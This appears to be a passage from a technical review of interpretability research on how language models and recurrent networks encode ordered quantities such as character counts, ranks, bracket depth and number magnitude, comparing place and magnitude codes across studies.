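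Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the rotation to make the comparison, which has the advantage that a head can respond to one particular distance and not to smaller ones. But this argument rules out encoding the numbers along a line only when the head has no input besides the two numbers.

### Training Llama toward a line

An experiment on another model comes closer to testing whether a straight line would be enough in practice. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also encodes the character count along a helix-like curve, most clearly at layer 5. The model is not very good at breaking lines. For widths up to 300 characters, its first predicted break is off by 13.5 characters on average.

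The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to the layers up to layer 5. They trained these weights only to move the layer-5 activations toward a chosen arrangement of the counts, without any feedback on whether the model's line breaks were right. For comparison, they trained the same weights in the ordinary way on the text itself.

| What the added weights learned to match | Average error in characters |
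| --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 13.5 |
| A helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| An evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| A circle | 8.2 |
| The count itself, as read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| A helix | 7.3 |
| The text, including its line breaks | 4.6 |

The helix was the best of the internal targets, but the line produced more than four fifths of the helix's improvement, and the plain count produced nine tenths. If the task required a curve, we might expect pushing the model toward a line to do harm, or at least to help much less.

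The experiment doesn't replace the curve with a line, though, because training toward a line controls the activations only along the linear probe's direction. The model can keep its curve in all the others. Most of the benefit also seems to lie outside the trained directions. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix coordinates into the original model, its error only fell from 13.5 to 12.9.

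They also deleted directions from the original model. Deleting the three main principal components of the averages raised its error on lines of 150 characters from 7.6 to 22.5. Deleting the three directions of their probes instead, including that of the linear probe for the count, had little effect at widths up to 150. So Llama 3.1 8B does not rely solely on the direction in which a linear probe finds the count. The first deletion doesn't show which code matters, because one of the three components rises almost steadily with the count, and deleting all three therefore removes a magnitude component along with the bend.

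A stricter version of the experiment would delete the whole curve, write the count back along a single direction and retrain only the later layers. If those layers learned to break lines as well as before, neither argument would explain why the model uses a curve.

### Shorter ranges in the same model

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks several related quantities with different ranges, which allows a rough check on the role of range. Last, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word to decide whether the word fits. At about 90% of the model's depth, the vectors for these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding one vector of each kind gives a point for every pair of values, and a plane separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

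On real text, this plane distinguishes line endings from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen line ending above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word.

| Quantity | Range | Location | Shape of the value curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character count | 1–150 | Layer 2 | Six components hold 95% of the variance |
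| Characters remaining | Under 40 | Output of the boundary heads | Two components hold 92% |
| Characters remaining and next word's length | 1–15 | About 90% of the way through | Only moderately curved |
| Length of a single token | 1–14 | Embedding | Three components hold 70% |

In the first three rows, a shorter range goes with a flatter curve. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model can manage with a smaller subspace when it has fewer values to separate. Token length, in the last row, doesn't fit this pattern. It has the shortest range in the table, but three components capture less of its variance than two do for the characters remaining. It traces a circle in the first two components. Some of the leftover variance may be noise, since few tokens are very long, but the circle is hard to attribute to noise. Llama 3.1 70B also uses a visibly curved arrangement for string lengths of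 5 to 49.

Even the first three rows don't isolate the effect of range, because the layer and the task also change. The model uses the character count to find a match with the line width, which favors a place code. The final step compares two numbers to find the larger, which favors a magnitude code, and it takes place near the output. Either difference could flatten the curve even if the range had no effect. To isolate the range, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prose, one with lines of up to 30 characters and one with lines of up to 150, and compare the character count at the same layer.

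### Tuned features and line breaks in open models

Early replications in open models support the place code itself. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and searched existing dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 for the features whose average activity varies most with the character count. Ranking by variance can pick up features that peak in the middle of the range, which ranking by linear correlation would exclude.

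Many of the features they found have hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma near 69. Among the top 20 features in each model, the peaks cover almost the whole range from 0 to 149. In GPT-2 the tuning is less clean, and more of the features respond most strongly near the ends of the range.

Every line in the replication had the same width, so the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150. A feature that peaks at 62 characters could just as well be responding to the 88 that remain. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the width. The open-model features are still tuned to a position in the line, but the replication can't show whether they respond to the distance from the start of the line or the distance to the end.

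The models differ greatly in how well they break lines. Sinii and Balagansky counted how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one belonged.

| Models | Line breaks predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1% |

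Larger models do better within the Pythia and Qwen3 families, but size doesn't explain the differences between families. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, gets 19.7% of the line breaks right, while Pythia 410M, with about a quarter as many parameters, gets 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap to how much formatted text the training data contained. That is plausible, because counting characters would rarely improve the predictions of a model trained on few fixed-width lines. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their tokenizers and in how they represent token positions, and the researchers did not train either design on the other's data.

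A model does not always break lines better when a linear probe can predict its character count more accurately. At Pythia 160M's best layer, a probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.744, but the model gets only 36.1% of the breaks right. The best R² for Gemma 3 4B is 0.491, yet it gets at least 63.9% of the breaks right, as does every other Gemma 3 model. Gemma 3 4B may encode the count in a way that a linear probe reads poorly, or it may rely more on another quantity, such as the number of characters remaining.

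## A transformer trained only to compare items

A model that breaks lines has to recognize when a count reaches a target. Deciding which of two items comes first in an order takes less information, because only the sign of the difference between their positions matters. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers on this task alone and found that the item embeddings settled close to a straight line. Singh also offers a proof that training should favor a line, so the study is a good test of whether comparison leads to a magnitude code.

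### Learning an order from neighboring pairs

The experiment follows a design from psychology called transitive inference, in which people or animals learn that A comes before B and B before C, and then have to judge the order of A and C. In Singh's version, each item is a single token with no meaning of its own. The model receives two items and predicts which comes first in a hidden order. Training uses only pairs of neighbors in that order, and the test uses all the pairs that are farther apart.

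| Items | Width of the model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 32 | 18 | 72 |
| 15 | 32 | 28 | 182 |
| 20 | 64 | 38 | 342 |

Each pair counts twice in the table because the model sees it in both arrangements. The transformer has one layer with two attention heads. Singh trained it with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so penalizes long embeddings. All measurements come from the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, because the line appears late in training and decays afterward.

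Before training, the embeddings' positions along their first principal component are almost unrelated to the hidden order. At the chosen point in training, they rise with rank, with a correlation of 0.96 for 15 items, and the runs with 10 and 20 items show the same trend. This correlation alone does not show that the embeddings lie on a line, since the first component of the ten-value staircase code has a correlation of 0.99 with the value. Singh also found that the first component's share of the variance rose together with the accuracy on distant pairs, which is more informative here.

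The model's confidence, which Singh measured as the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, also grew steadily with the number of ranks between the two items. This resembles the *symbolic distance effect* in people and animals, who compare distant items faster and more accurately than close ones.

### Why a norm penalty favors a line

Singh's proof replaces the layers of the network with a single fixed direction w of length 1. The score of item i is the dot product of this direction with the item's embedding h_i:

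s_i = w · h_i

The model answers that item i comes before item j if s_j is larger than s_i. Training on neighbors requires each score to exceed the one before it by at least a margin γ:

s_{i+1} − s_i ≥ γ

Many sets of embeddings meet this condition. The proof assumes that weight decay selects the set with the smallest total squared length.

Each embedding has a part along w, of length |s_i|, and a part p_i perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras,

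|h_i|² = s_i² + |p_i|²

The part of each embedding perpendicular to w adds length without changing any score, so the solution with the shortest embeddings has no perpendicular part. All the embeddings then lie on a line along w, and the margins put them in the right order.

The items must also be evenly spaced along the line. If a gap is wider than γ, we can narrow it to γ by moving the items above it down and the items below it up, keeping the average score fixed. This leaves every other gap unchanged and reduces the total squared length, because the two groups are closer together. So in the solution with the smallest total squared length, every gap is exactly γ. Centering the scores on zero then minimizes the sum of their squares.

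For five items and a margin of 1, the solution is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table compares its objective value with those of four other arrangements that satisfy the same margins.

| Arrangement of five items | Total squared length |
| --- | --- |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 along w | 10 |
| −2.5, −1, 0, 1, 2.5 along w | 14.5 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, each with a perpendicular part of length 1 | 15 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along w | 30 |
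| Five mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length | 50 |

The argument applies to any task whose answer depends only on which of two scores is larger. It fails when the task requires exact identification, as line breaking does, because perpendicular components then help separate neighboring values. It is also weaker for a language model, which uses the same vector for many other purposes. Dimensions that distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday in other ways don't waste length if they help predict the next word. So in a general model, we should expect a straight direction within a larger vector, the rest of which can take any shape.

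### Comparing items in a place code

In all three of Singh's setups, the model had more dimensions than items, so it could have encoded each item in its own dimension. That would be a place code with the narrowest possible bumps, as in the last row of the table.

Such a code makes comparison easy. Yang and Maass (2026) show in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* that a single linear neuron can read the order from perpendicular item vectors. For five items with one dimension each, the weights (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) give each item's rank. During training, whenever the neuron ranks a pair wrongly or by too small a margin, it adds a fraction of the higher item's vector to its weights and subtracts the same fraction of the lower item's. Yang and Maass prove that this process ends after finitely many corrections for any order. With ten items and training only on neighboring pairs,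 it took 93.6 corrections on average, and the item vectors never changed.

The disadvantage of the place code is that it needs longer vectors. If the readout has length 1, as in Singh's proof, each of the five perpendicular vectors needs a squared length of 10 to produce the required margins. Their total squared length is five times that of the line, and for N items it is N times that of the line. In a real network, weight decay also shrinks the readout, so the required length is split between the readout and the vectors. The ratio then drops to √N, or about 3.9 for 15 items, so the line still needs less length.

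Either code can therefore solve the task, and the norm penalty selects the line. Singh's runs support this. Without weight decay, the embeddings never became ordered by rank. Even with weight decay, the 15-item model answered almost all its training pairs correctly well before the line formed, so it did not need the line for those comparisons.

The symbolic distance effect can't distinguish the two codes either. Five perpendicular vectors read with the weights above produce the same score differences as five points on a line, so confidence would grow with distance in both cases. For example, in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on an invented ranking of nine sports teams, again showing them only neighbors. In one version they trained only the final readout, so the models' internal representations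 of the teams could not change. Accuracy on new pairs still rose with distance.

### Why the ends of the line stretch

In Singh's plots, the first and last items lie farther out than they would if evenly spaced, while the middle items bunch together. Singh attributes this to the number of constraints on each item. An end item has only one neighbor, while a middle item has two, so the end items can supposedly drift outward with less penalty.

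This doesn't follow from the optimization problem in the proof. The problem already gives the end items only one neighbor each, and its only solution has the items evenly spaced. Moving an item outward increases the penalty most at the ends, because the penalty is the square of the score. A step from 2 to 2.5 adds 2.25, while a step from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.25.

A softer version of the problem does stretch the ends. Cheng and Lippl analyze a readout that aims for a difference of 1 between neighbors but balances its squared errors against the size of its weights. When the two items of a pair have separate representations, the rank of item j out of n is

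r_j = sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)λ) / [sinh((n + 1)λ/2) − sinh((n − 1)λ/2)]

where λ grows with the strength of the penalty. For five items and a penalty of 0.05 in the theory's units, λ is 0.315 and the gaps are 0.84, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.84.

The middle gaps shrink more because widening one of them pushes more items away from the center. In this example, each gap falls short of 1 by a tenth of the sum of the ranks beyond it. One item, with a rank of 1.60, lies beyond an end gap, so that gap falls short by 0.16, while two items, with ranks of 1.60 and 0.76, lie beyond a middle gap, which falls short by 0.24. Cross-entropy, the loss that Singh used, has the same effect, since widening a gap also lowers it by less and less as the gap grows. The gaps become equal only as the penalty approaches zero.

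The theory includes another cause of stretching, which remains even when the penalty vanishes. A network can partly memorize the answer to each training pair, so the ranks contribute less to those answers. Cheng and Lippl represent the amount of memorization by a number between 0 and 1, and it is about 0.15 for a typical network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. At that value, their formula gives gaps of 0.62, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.62 for five items.

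Singh's explanation fits the course of learning better than the final result. In Yang and Maass's neuron, corrections push the end items only outward but push the middle items in both directions. When learning stops as soon as the order is right, the ranks form an S-shaped curve with stretched ends.

Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length, may also contribute, but the proof doesn't include it. Suppose every vector also contains a constant part of length 3, perpendicular to the line. The rescaled vectors then give evenly spaced readings of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 only if the original positions are −4, −1.31, 0, 1.31 and 4. Varying the weight decay and removing the normalization would help show which of these causes matters in Singh's model.

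### When the prompt contains the order

Training on a comparison task can also produce a transformer with no number line. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers to compare neighbors among seven images, A to G. In one condition the order stayed the same during training, so the model had to store it in its weights. This model judged distant pairs correctly more often than chance, and did better the farther apart the two images were. The first principal component of its final-layer activity arranged the pairs by signed distance, from G–A at one end to A–G at the other.

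In the other condition, every prompt had a new order and listed all the neighboring pairs with their answers. The questions were still about which item ranks higher, but the model learned to answer them by finding the queried pair in the list and copying its answer. It failed on distant pairs unless they included an item from one end of the order, and its activity was not arranged by distance.

Geerts and colleagues changed this outcome by first training the model to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. The model then inferred the order of distant pairs, and its activity was again arranged by distance. The code therefore depends on whether matching is enough to answer the question and on what the model learned earlier, as well as on the form of the question.

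In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the direction along which rank increases. They trained small transformers on a fixed order of seven items, located this direction and erased it at every layer. The models' accuracy on the order they had learned fell substantially, but they could still reason step by step from an order listed in the prompt. Erasing the corresponding direction in Qwen3-32B had the same effect on questions about the populations of US states.

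This causal evidence, which Singh's study does not provide, shows that the models depend on one direction to compare familiar items. The items need not lie on a line, though, because a linear readout from a place code also uses one direction and would fail if researchers erased it.

A model also has to see the same order often enough for storing it to be useful. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 conflicting orders of the same items. When a few of these dominated, the networks became accurate on familiar orders without help from the prompt. When all were equally common, the networks were less accurate from memory but better at reasoning from an order listed in the prompt. The order of numbers by size never changes, so training on numbers should favor storing it.

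### Digits, months and sizes in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Singh looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Singh gave the model the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", each on its own, and averaged the residual stream over each input's tokens.

For digits, the second principal component has a correlation of about 0.81 with rank, while the first mainly separates 0 from the other digits. The size adjectives are also in order, with the smallest at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. For months, the correlation is only 0.41. Singh interprets this as a sign that the calendar is a cycle, which a line cannot represent without separating December from January.

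The months could also be poorly ordered. Singh searched the top three components for the one that best matches rank. If twelve items were in random order, the best of three components would have an average correlation with rank of about 0.4. A direct test of the cycle would check whether December lies next to January.

The results for digits and sizes are stronger, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a comparison task, because Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to predict text and Singh neither asked it to compare anything nor changed its activations. When tested on digits left out of the fit, the linear probe for digits did worse than guessing the average in some middle layers, which Singh attributes to the unusual position of 0. The probe directions for the three sets are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model has no single direction for order in general.

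### Directions for birth years and populations

There is older evidence that language models represent some quantities along straight directions. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for birth years, death years, populations, elevations, longitudes and latitudes, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They then looked for directions in the vectors representing those names that predicted the model's answers.

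Seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Two or three directions usually reached 80% of the best fit, and two to six reached 95%. A straight magnitude code would need only one direction, but some of the extra directions may carry facts correlated with the quantity, such as a person's nationality or profession.

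Heinzerling and Inui also moved the vectors along these directions. The model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. As they moved the vector further along one direction, the answer rose to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. In the opposite direction, it fell to 1880. The answer passed through intermediate values, as expected with a magnitude code, though in large jumps. Other directions worked less well. Along the one that best predicted birth years, the answer dropped to 1619 and then returned to the 1800s as they moved the vector further.

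Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, saw Llama 3.1 8B skip intermediate ages. They intervened close to the output, while Heinzerling and Inui changed the representation of the person or place in the question. The studies also used different models and quantities, so where they intervened is only one possible reason for the different results.

The questions about birth years required the model to recall a value, not compare two. A monotone direction can therefore form in a model that was not trained only on comparisons. However, ordinary text contains many comparisons, and models use such directions when comparing quantities. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) examined questions that compare two people or places and found small linear subspaces that predicted each numeric property with a fit above 0.8. Changing the activity in these subspaces reversed the models' answers more often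 than changing it in random directions, although the difference was small for latitude.

### The same numbers in different tasks

If the current task determined the code, a language model might arrange its representations of numbers differently for different tasks. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, tested this with the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math. Their sentences used the numbers as quantities, in comparisons, in sums and products, as neighbors in a sequence, and as examples of odd or prime numbers.

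The numbers occupied a largely separate subspace for each task. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main components for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance for another. But the numbers were arranged in much the same way within each subspace. After rotating, shifting and rescaling one task's numbers to match another's, Hu and colleagues measured an average mismatch of about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

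In both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the similarity between two numbers fell almost linearly with the distance between them. This held for comparisons, quantities and arithmetic. The near-linear decline is evidence against bumps as narrow as those in the ten-value place code, whose similarities level off near zero, but not against wider bumps.

Questions about odd and prime numbers were the exception, and Hu and colleagues left them out of the analysis of distances because their structure differed. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even numbers is almost perpendicular (88.8°) to the direction for size, so the model can encode whether a number is odd or even while keeping the numbers in order.

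So the task in a prompt seems to change where a model puts its numbers more than how it arranges them. But all these tasks used the same trained weights, so the experiment can't show how a model would arrange numbers if it had learned only one task. To find out, researchers could train matching transformers on the same items with the same weight decay, some to compare two items and others to identify single items exactly.

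## Four ordered variables in three open models

Researchers can also compare quantities within a single trained model, which keeps width, architecture and training text constant. In a July 2026 workshop paper, Bassi and Tomar compared how Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They propose that a clean one-dimensional curve with place-like features forms when the model can read the value from the current token. Their results fit this proposal poorly, but show that one model can arrange different variables in different ways.

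### How the study classified features and heads

Bassi and Tomar labeled tokens in code, tables and web text. Bracket depth ran from 0 to 10, indentation from 0 to 5 levels, table rows from 0 to 14 and table columns from 0 to 8. They labeled numbers only by order of magnitude, from 0 for single digits to 8 for hundreds of millions. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tokens and tested it on another 1,000. They also averaged the residual stream for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance between the averages.

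For the Gemma models, they used existing dictionaries of about 16,000 sparse features and picked the 20 features whose average activity varied most with the value. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotone if its tuning curve rose or fell almost throughout.

These two labels don't correspond exactly to place and magnitude codes. A feature that is active only at depth 0 is both selective and monotone. The test for selectivity also depends on the variable's range. With bumps of width s = 1, as in the ten-value example, a bump in the middle of the 11 bracket depths peaks at 4.4 times its mean over all the depths, but one in the middle of the six indentation levels peaks at only 2.4 times its mean over the levels. In a perfect place code for indentation with bumps of this width, only the features for levels 0 and 5 would therefore count as selective.

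Bassi and Tomar tested whether attention heads rearrange the values by multiplying the averages by each head's query matrix, which the head applies to the current token. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after this step, so a head that keeps the relative distances scores 0. They also checked whether the values stayed in order along the first component.

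### Results for each variable

The table gives the best probe scores for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B, in that order, and the feature counts for the two Gemma models. No dictionary existed for Qwen3-4B, and the published counts leave out table columns.

| Variable | Probe score on new tokens | Components for 90% of the variance | Selective features out of 20 | Monotone features out of 20 |
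| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket depth | 54%, 53%, 57% | 1 | 15 and 9 | 4 and 5 |
| Table column | 98%, 99.6%, 99% | 1 | – | – |
| Indentation | 94%, 95%, 94% | 2–3 | 7 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Table row | 75%, 82%, 80% | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54, 0.55, 0.69 | 4–5 | 12 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

Bassi and Tomar regard the bracket and column results as a replication of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that curve spans six components and the ten-value place code needs four, whereas a single component suggests a magnitude code. By number of components alone, order of magnitude looks more like a place code than bracket depth does.

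The feature counts for numbers are ambiguous too. Many selective features and no monotone ones would be expected from a place code, but the tuning curves are erratic, so Bassi and Tomar conclude that the dictionary finds no orderly family of features.

They also replaced a token's activity along the top three components with that of a token with a different value. For every variable except numbers, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 26 to 83 percentage points, while doing the same along three random directions changed it by 1 point at most. The experiment shows that the probe relies on these components. It doesn't test whether the model's output depends on them, as the paper notes, although the abstract on the conference website calls the result causal confirmation. The random directions are also a weak control, since three directions out of more than 2,000 contain very little information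 about any variable.

### Whether the token gives the value away

Bassi and Tomar classify bracket depth and table column as locally computable, meaning the model can work them out from the token itself. They say that indentation and table row require information from several positions, and that the size of a number requires the model to extract meaning. As evidence, they note that the averages for bracket depth are already largely organized in the embeddings and that attention heads barely rearrange them (the highest twist score for brackets is 0.13).

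A bracket does not determine its own depth, however. In the string "(()())", the depth after each token is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The opening bracket appears at depths 1 and 2 and the closing bracket at depths 1 and 0, but each always has the same embedding. At the embedding layer, the averages for different depths can therefore differ only because the depths contain different mixtures of tokens. If the label is the depth after the token, only a closing bracket can have depth 0, so depth 0 would have a distinct average even in a network that does not count. Tracking table columns also requires counting, in this case the separators since the start of the row, unless a cell's contents reveal its column.

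The probe results suggest the same. The bracket probe was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens but only 53 to 57% accurate on new ones. That is well above the 9% expected from guessing, but far below what we would expect if the token determined the depth. Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap to chance associations between particular tokens and depths in the training set.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how another model computes nesting depth. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which makes the computations easier to follow. When the model must close a list with either one bracket or two, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. It writes the result into a single dimension of the residual stream, where a larger value means deeper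 nesting. A later head applies a threshold to this value.

This is a magnitude code, and the averaging gives it a weakness. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, while one among ten averages 0.1, so a long nested list can look shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists mislead both this model and ordinary transformers of similar ability. The sparse weights may have favored a one-dimensional code, since each neuron can take input from only a few dimensions. The task also needs only a threshold between flat and nested lists. But the example shows that a network can compute nesting depth from many tokens and still store it in a very simple code.

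A value doesn't have to be readable from a single token to have a clean place code. Claude 3.5 Haiku has one for the character count, which depends on every token since the last line break. Being readable from a single token also isn't enough to produce a one-component curve. A token's length can be read from the token itself, but its curve in Claude's embeddings needs more than three components.

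### Depth 0 and the other bracket depths

The single component for bracket depth may mostly separate depth 0 from everything else. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction as each other, while the average for depth 0 points in a different one. If ten averages coincided and one lay elsewhere, the first component would hold all the variance, even though the model would distinguish only inside brackets from outside.

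An outlier can also hide an orderly arrangement. Suppose depths 1 to 10 lie one step apart on a straight line and depth 0 lies off to the side, at right angles to the middle of the line. Once depth 0 is about 29 steps away, roughly three times the length of the line, the first component holds 90% of the variance and runs from depth 0 to the rest. The same would be true if the other ten depths were in random order with the same overall spread. The nearly identical directions of the averages don't settle whether the depths are in order, because the averages could share a large common part or differ mainly in length.

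The three features that Bassi and Tomar plot for bracket depth in Gemma 2 2B don't show whether depth has a place code either. One responds only at depth 0, one rises steadily, and one peaks at the maximum depth. A peak inside the range would distinguish a place code from features that only rise or fall, but none of the three has one. Bassi and Tomar mention other features that peak at specific depths. The depth-0 feature is also among the top 20 for other variables, and they describe it as a detector for the beginning of a structure. Repeating the analysis without depth 0, using a single type of bracket, would show whether the remaining depths lie in order.

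### Numbers grouped by order of magnitude

The numbers 10 to 99 all have the same label, as do those from 100 to 999. Averaging over such a group removes any code for the values within it. A feature tuned to numbers around 40 would appear to be tuned to all two-digit numbers, so it would look selective and not monotone, like many of the features in the study. A periodic code for the last digit would largely cancel out.

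Tokenization complicates the measurement further. According to *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits. At the first digit of 480, a transformer has not yet processed the other two, so its activations there can't show that the number has three digits unless the earlier context indicates it. If the labels include first digits, the averages mix positions where the activations can encode the number's size with positions where they can't.

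The probes for numbers are also weak. Their R² was above 0.93 on the training tokens, but in deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B it was negative on new tokens, so the probe did worse than guessing the average. With 3,584 dimensions and 4,000 training tokens, a probe can fit a lot of noise. Wu and colleagues, who tested numbers one by one, found orderly tuning curves in Gemma and Qwen models. The erratic features in this study may therefore be due more to the labels than to the models.

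### Why Qwen differs from Gemma

Heads in Qwen3-4B seem to rearrange some variables much more than those in the two Gemma models. For indentation, the highest twist score is 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. For numbers, it is 0.72 in Qwen and 0.21 and 0.29 in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar report a difference of 4 to 10 times, but these maxima differ by 2.4 to 3.8 times. In Qwen's middle layers, the averages for indentation and table rows also collapse onto a single component, which doesn't happen in the Gemma models.

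Width can't explain this, because *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists a width of 2,560 for Qwen3-4B, which is between the two Gemma models' widths of 2,304 and 3,584. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the cause may be rotary position embeddings, which encode token positions by rotating the vectors that heads compare. But Gemma 2 uses them, and so does Qwen3, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). Qwen3-4B has more heads per layer, 32 compared with 8 and 16 in the Gemma models, and the models also differ in training data and normalization.

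The difference may instead come from the first token of each text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models give a few tokens enormous values in a few dimensions. These spikes appear abruptly in early layers and last until near the end of the network. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) found that layer 6 of Qwen3-4B adds about 11,000 to one dimension of the first token, but only about 5 to that dimension of ordinary text tokens. Almost every token in the vocabulary produced this spike when it came first.

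If first tokens were 1% of the tokens at indentation level 0, they would shift the average for that level by about 110 in one dimension. The first component would then mostly separate level 0 from the rest, regardless of how the model arranged the levels. Gemma has a special token for the start of a text, and the spike could occur on that token, which would have no label. The spike is also smaller in Gemma. In a vision-language model built on Gemma 2 2B, Ngnawé and colleagues found that it grew over many layers to about 1,400.

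A similar collapse occurs without any ordered variable. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured how many components account for 95% of the variance in activations for ordinary words. Very few were enough in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, while the number fell gradually in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The sharp collapse coincided with unusually large values in a few dimensions, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

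Such a spike could also raise the twist scores. Bassi and Tomar multiply the query matrix by the raw averages, but a real head receives each token's vector after normalization, which gives the first token's vector the same length as any other. If the query matrix largely ignores the spiking dimension, the distances after multiplication will differ greatly from those before, even if the head does nothing special with indentation.

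Qwen's strongest heads for indentation keep the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, while its strongest heads for numbers reach at most 0.23. With six levels, swapping levels 1 and 3 still gives a correlation of 0.77. If level 0 stood apart and the other five came in random order, about one head in six would reach that score by chance. The order is therefore some evidence of a real arrangement, but weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. An easy test of the whole explanation would be to leave out the first token of every text and recompute the averages.

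### Rows and columns of the same tables

Comparing table rows with columns in the Gemma models avoids several of these problems. Both variables come from the same synthetic tables, so the text, the tokenizer and the model are identical. Yet the averages for columns lie close to a line, while those for rows need three or four components. The probes also identify columns almost perfectly but get 18 to 25% of the rows wrong.

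Width and architecture alone can't determine how a model arranges a quantity, because both are the same for rows and columns, though they could still matter in combination with another factor. The comparison doesn't identify that factor, since there are 15 rows and nine columns, and the model has to look much further back to count rows. Tables with equal numbers of rows and columns would remove the difference in range. The difference in arrangement also doesn't appear in every model. Gurnee and colleagues found curves like that of the character count for both rows and columns in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

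## How the number of available dimensions affects the code

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network at several widths. The smallest networks marked each token's position in a sequence by magnitude alone, while the largest gave each position its own directions.

### Repeating a sequence with 48 to 1,024 dimensions

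The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they carry forward in a single state vector. For each dimension of that vector, a gate sets how much of the new input replaces the old content. The networks read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. While repeating, a network receives each token it has just produced as its next input. The two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of the test sequences without a mistake, and the larger ones practically all of them.

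To find out how the state stores the order, Csordás and colleagues edited it after the network had read the sequence, then checked whether the output changed as intended. They tried three kinds of edit:

- The position edit assumes that each position has its own subspace, and replaces its contents with those from another sequence.
- The pair edit assumes that each subspace holds two adjacent tokens.
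- The scale edit assumes that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs and that its scale indicates its position. To change the third token from b to c, it adds the difference between their vectors, multiplied by the scale for third place.

| Dimensions in the state | Position edit | Pair edit | Scale edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
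| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The other two edits fail at 48 and 64 dimensions, which is evidence that networks of those sizes rely on scale alone. The scale edit's success doesn't show this, because that edit works at every size. The gates' behavior also fits a reliance on scale in small networks. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. With 1,024 dimensions, individual gates close abruptly at different positions, which leaves each token in its own dimensions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the scale edit can imitate this pattern because it learns a separate decay rate for each dimension.

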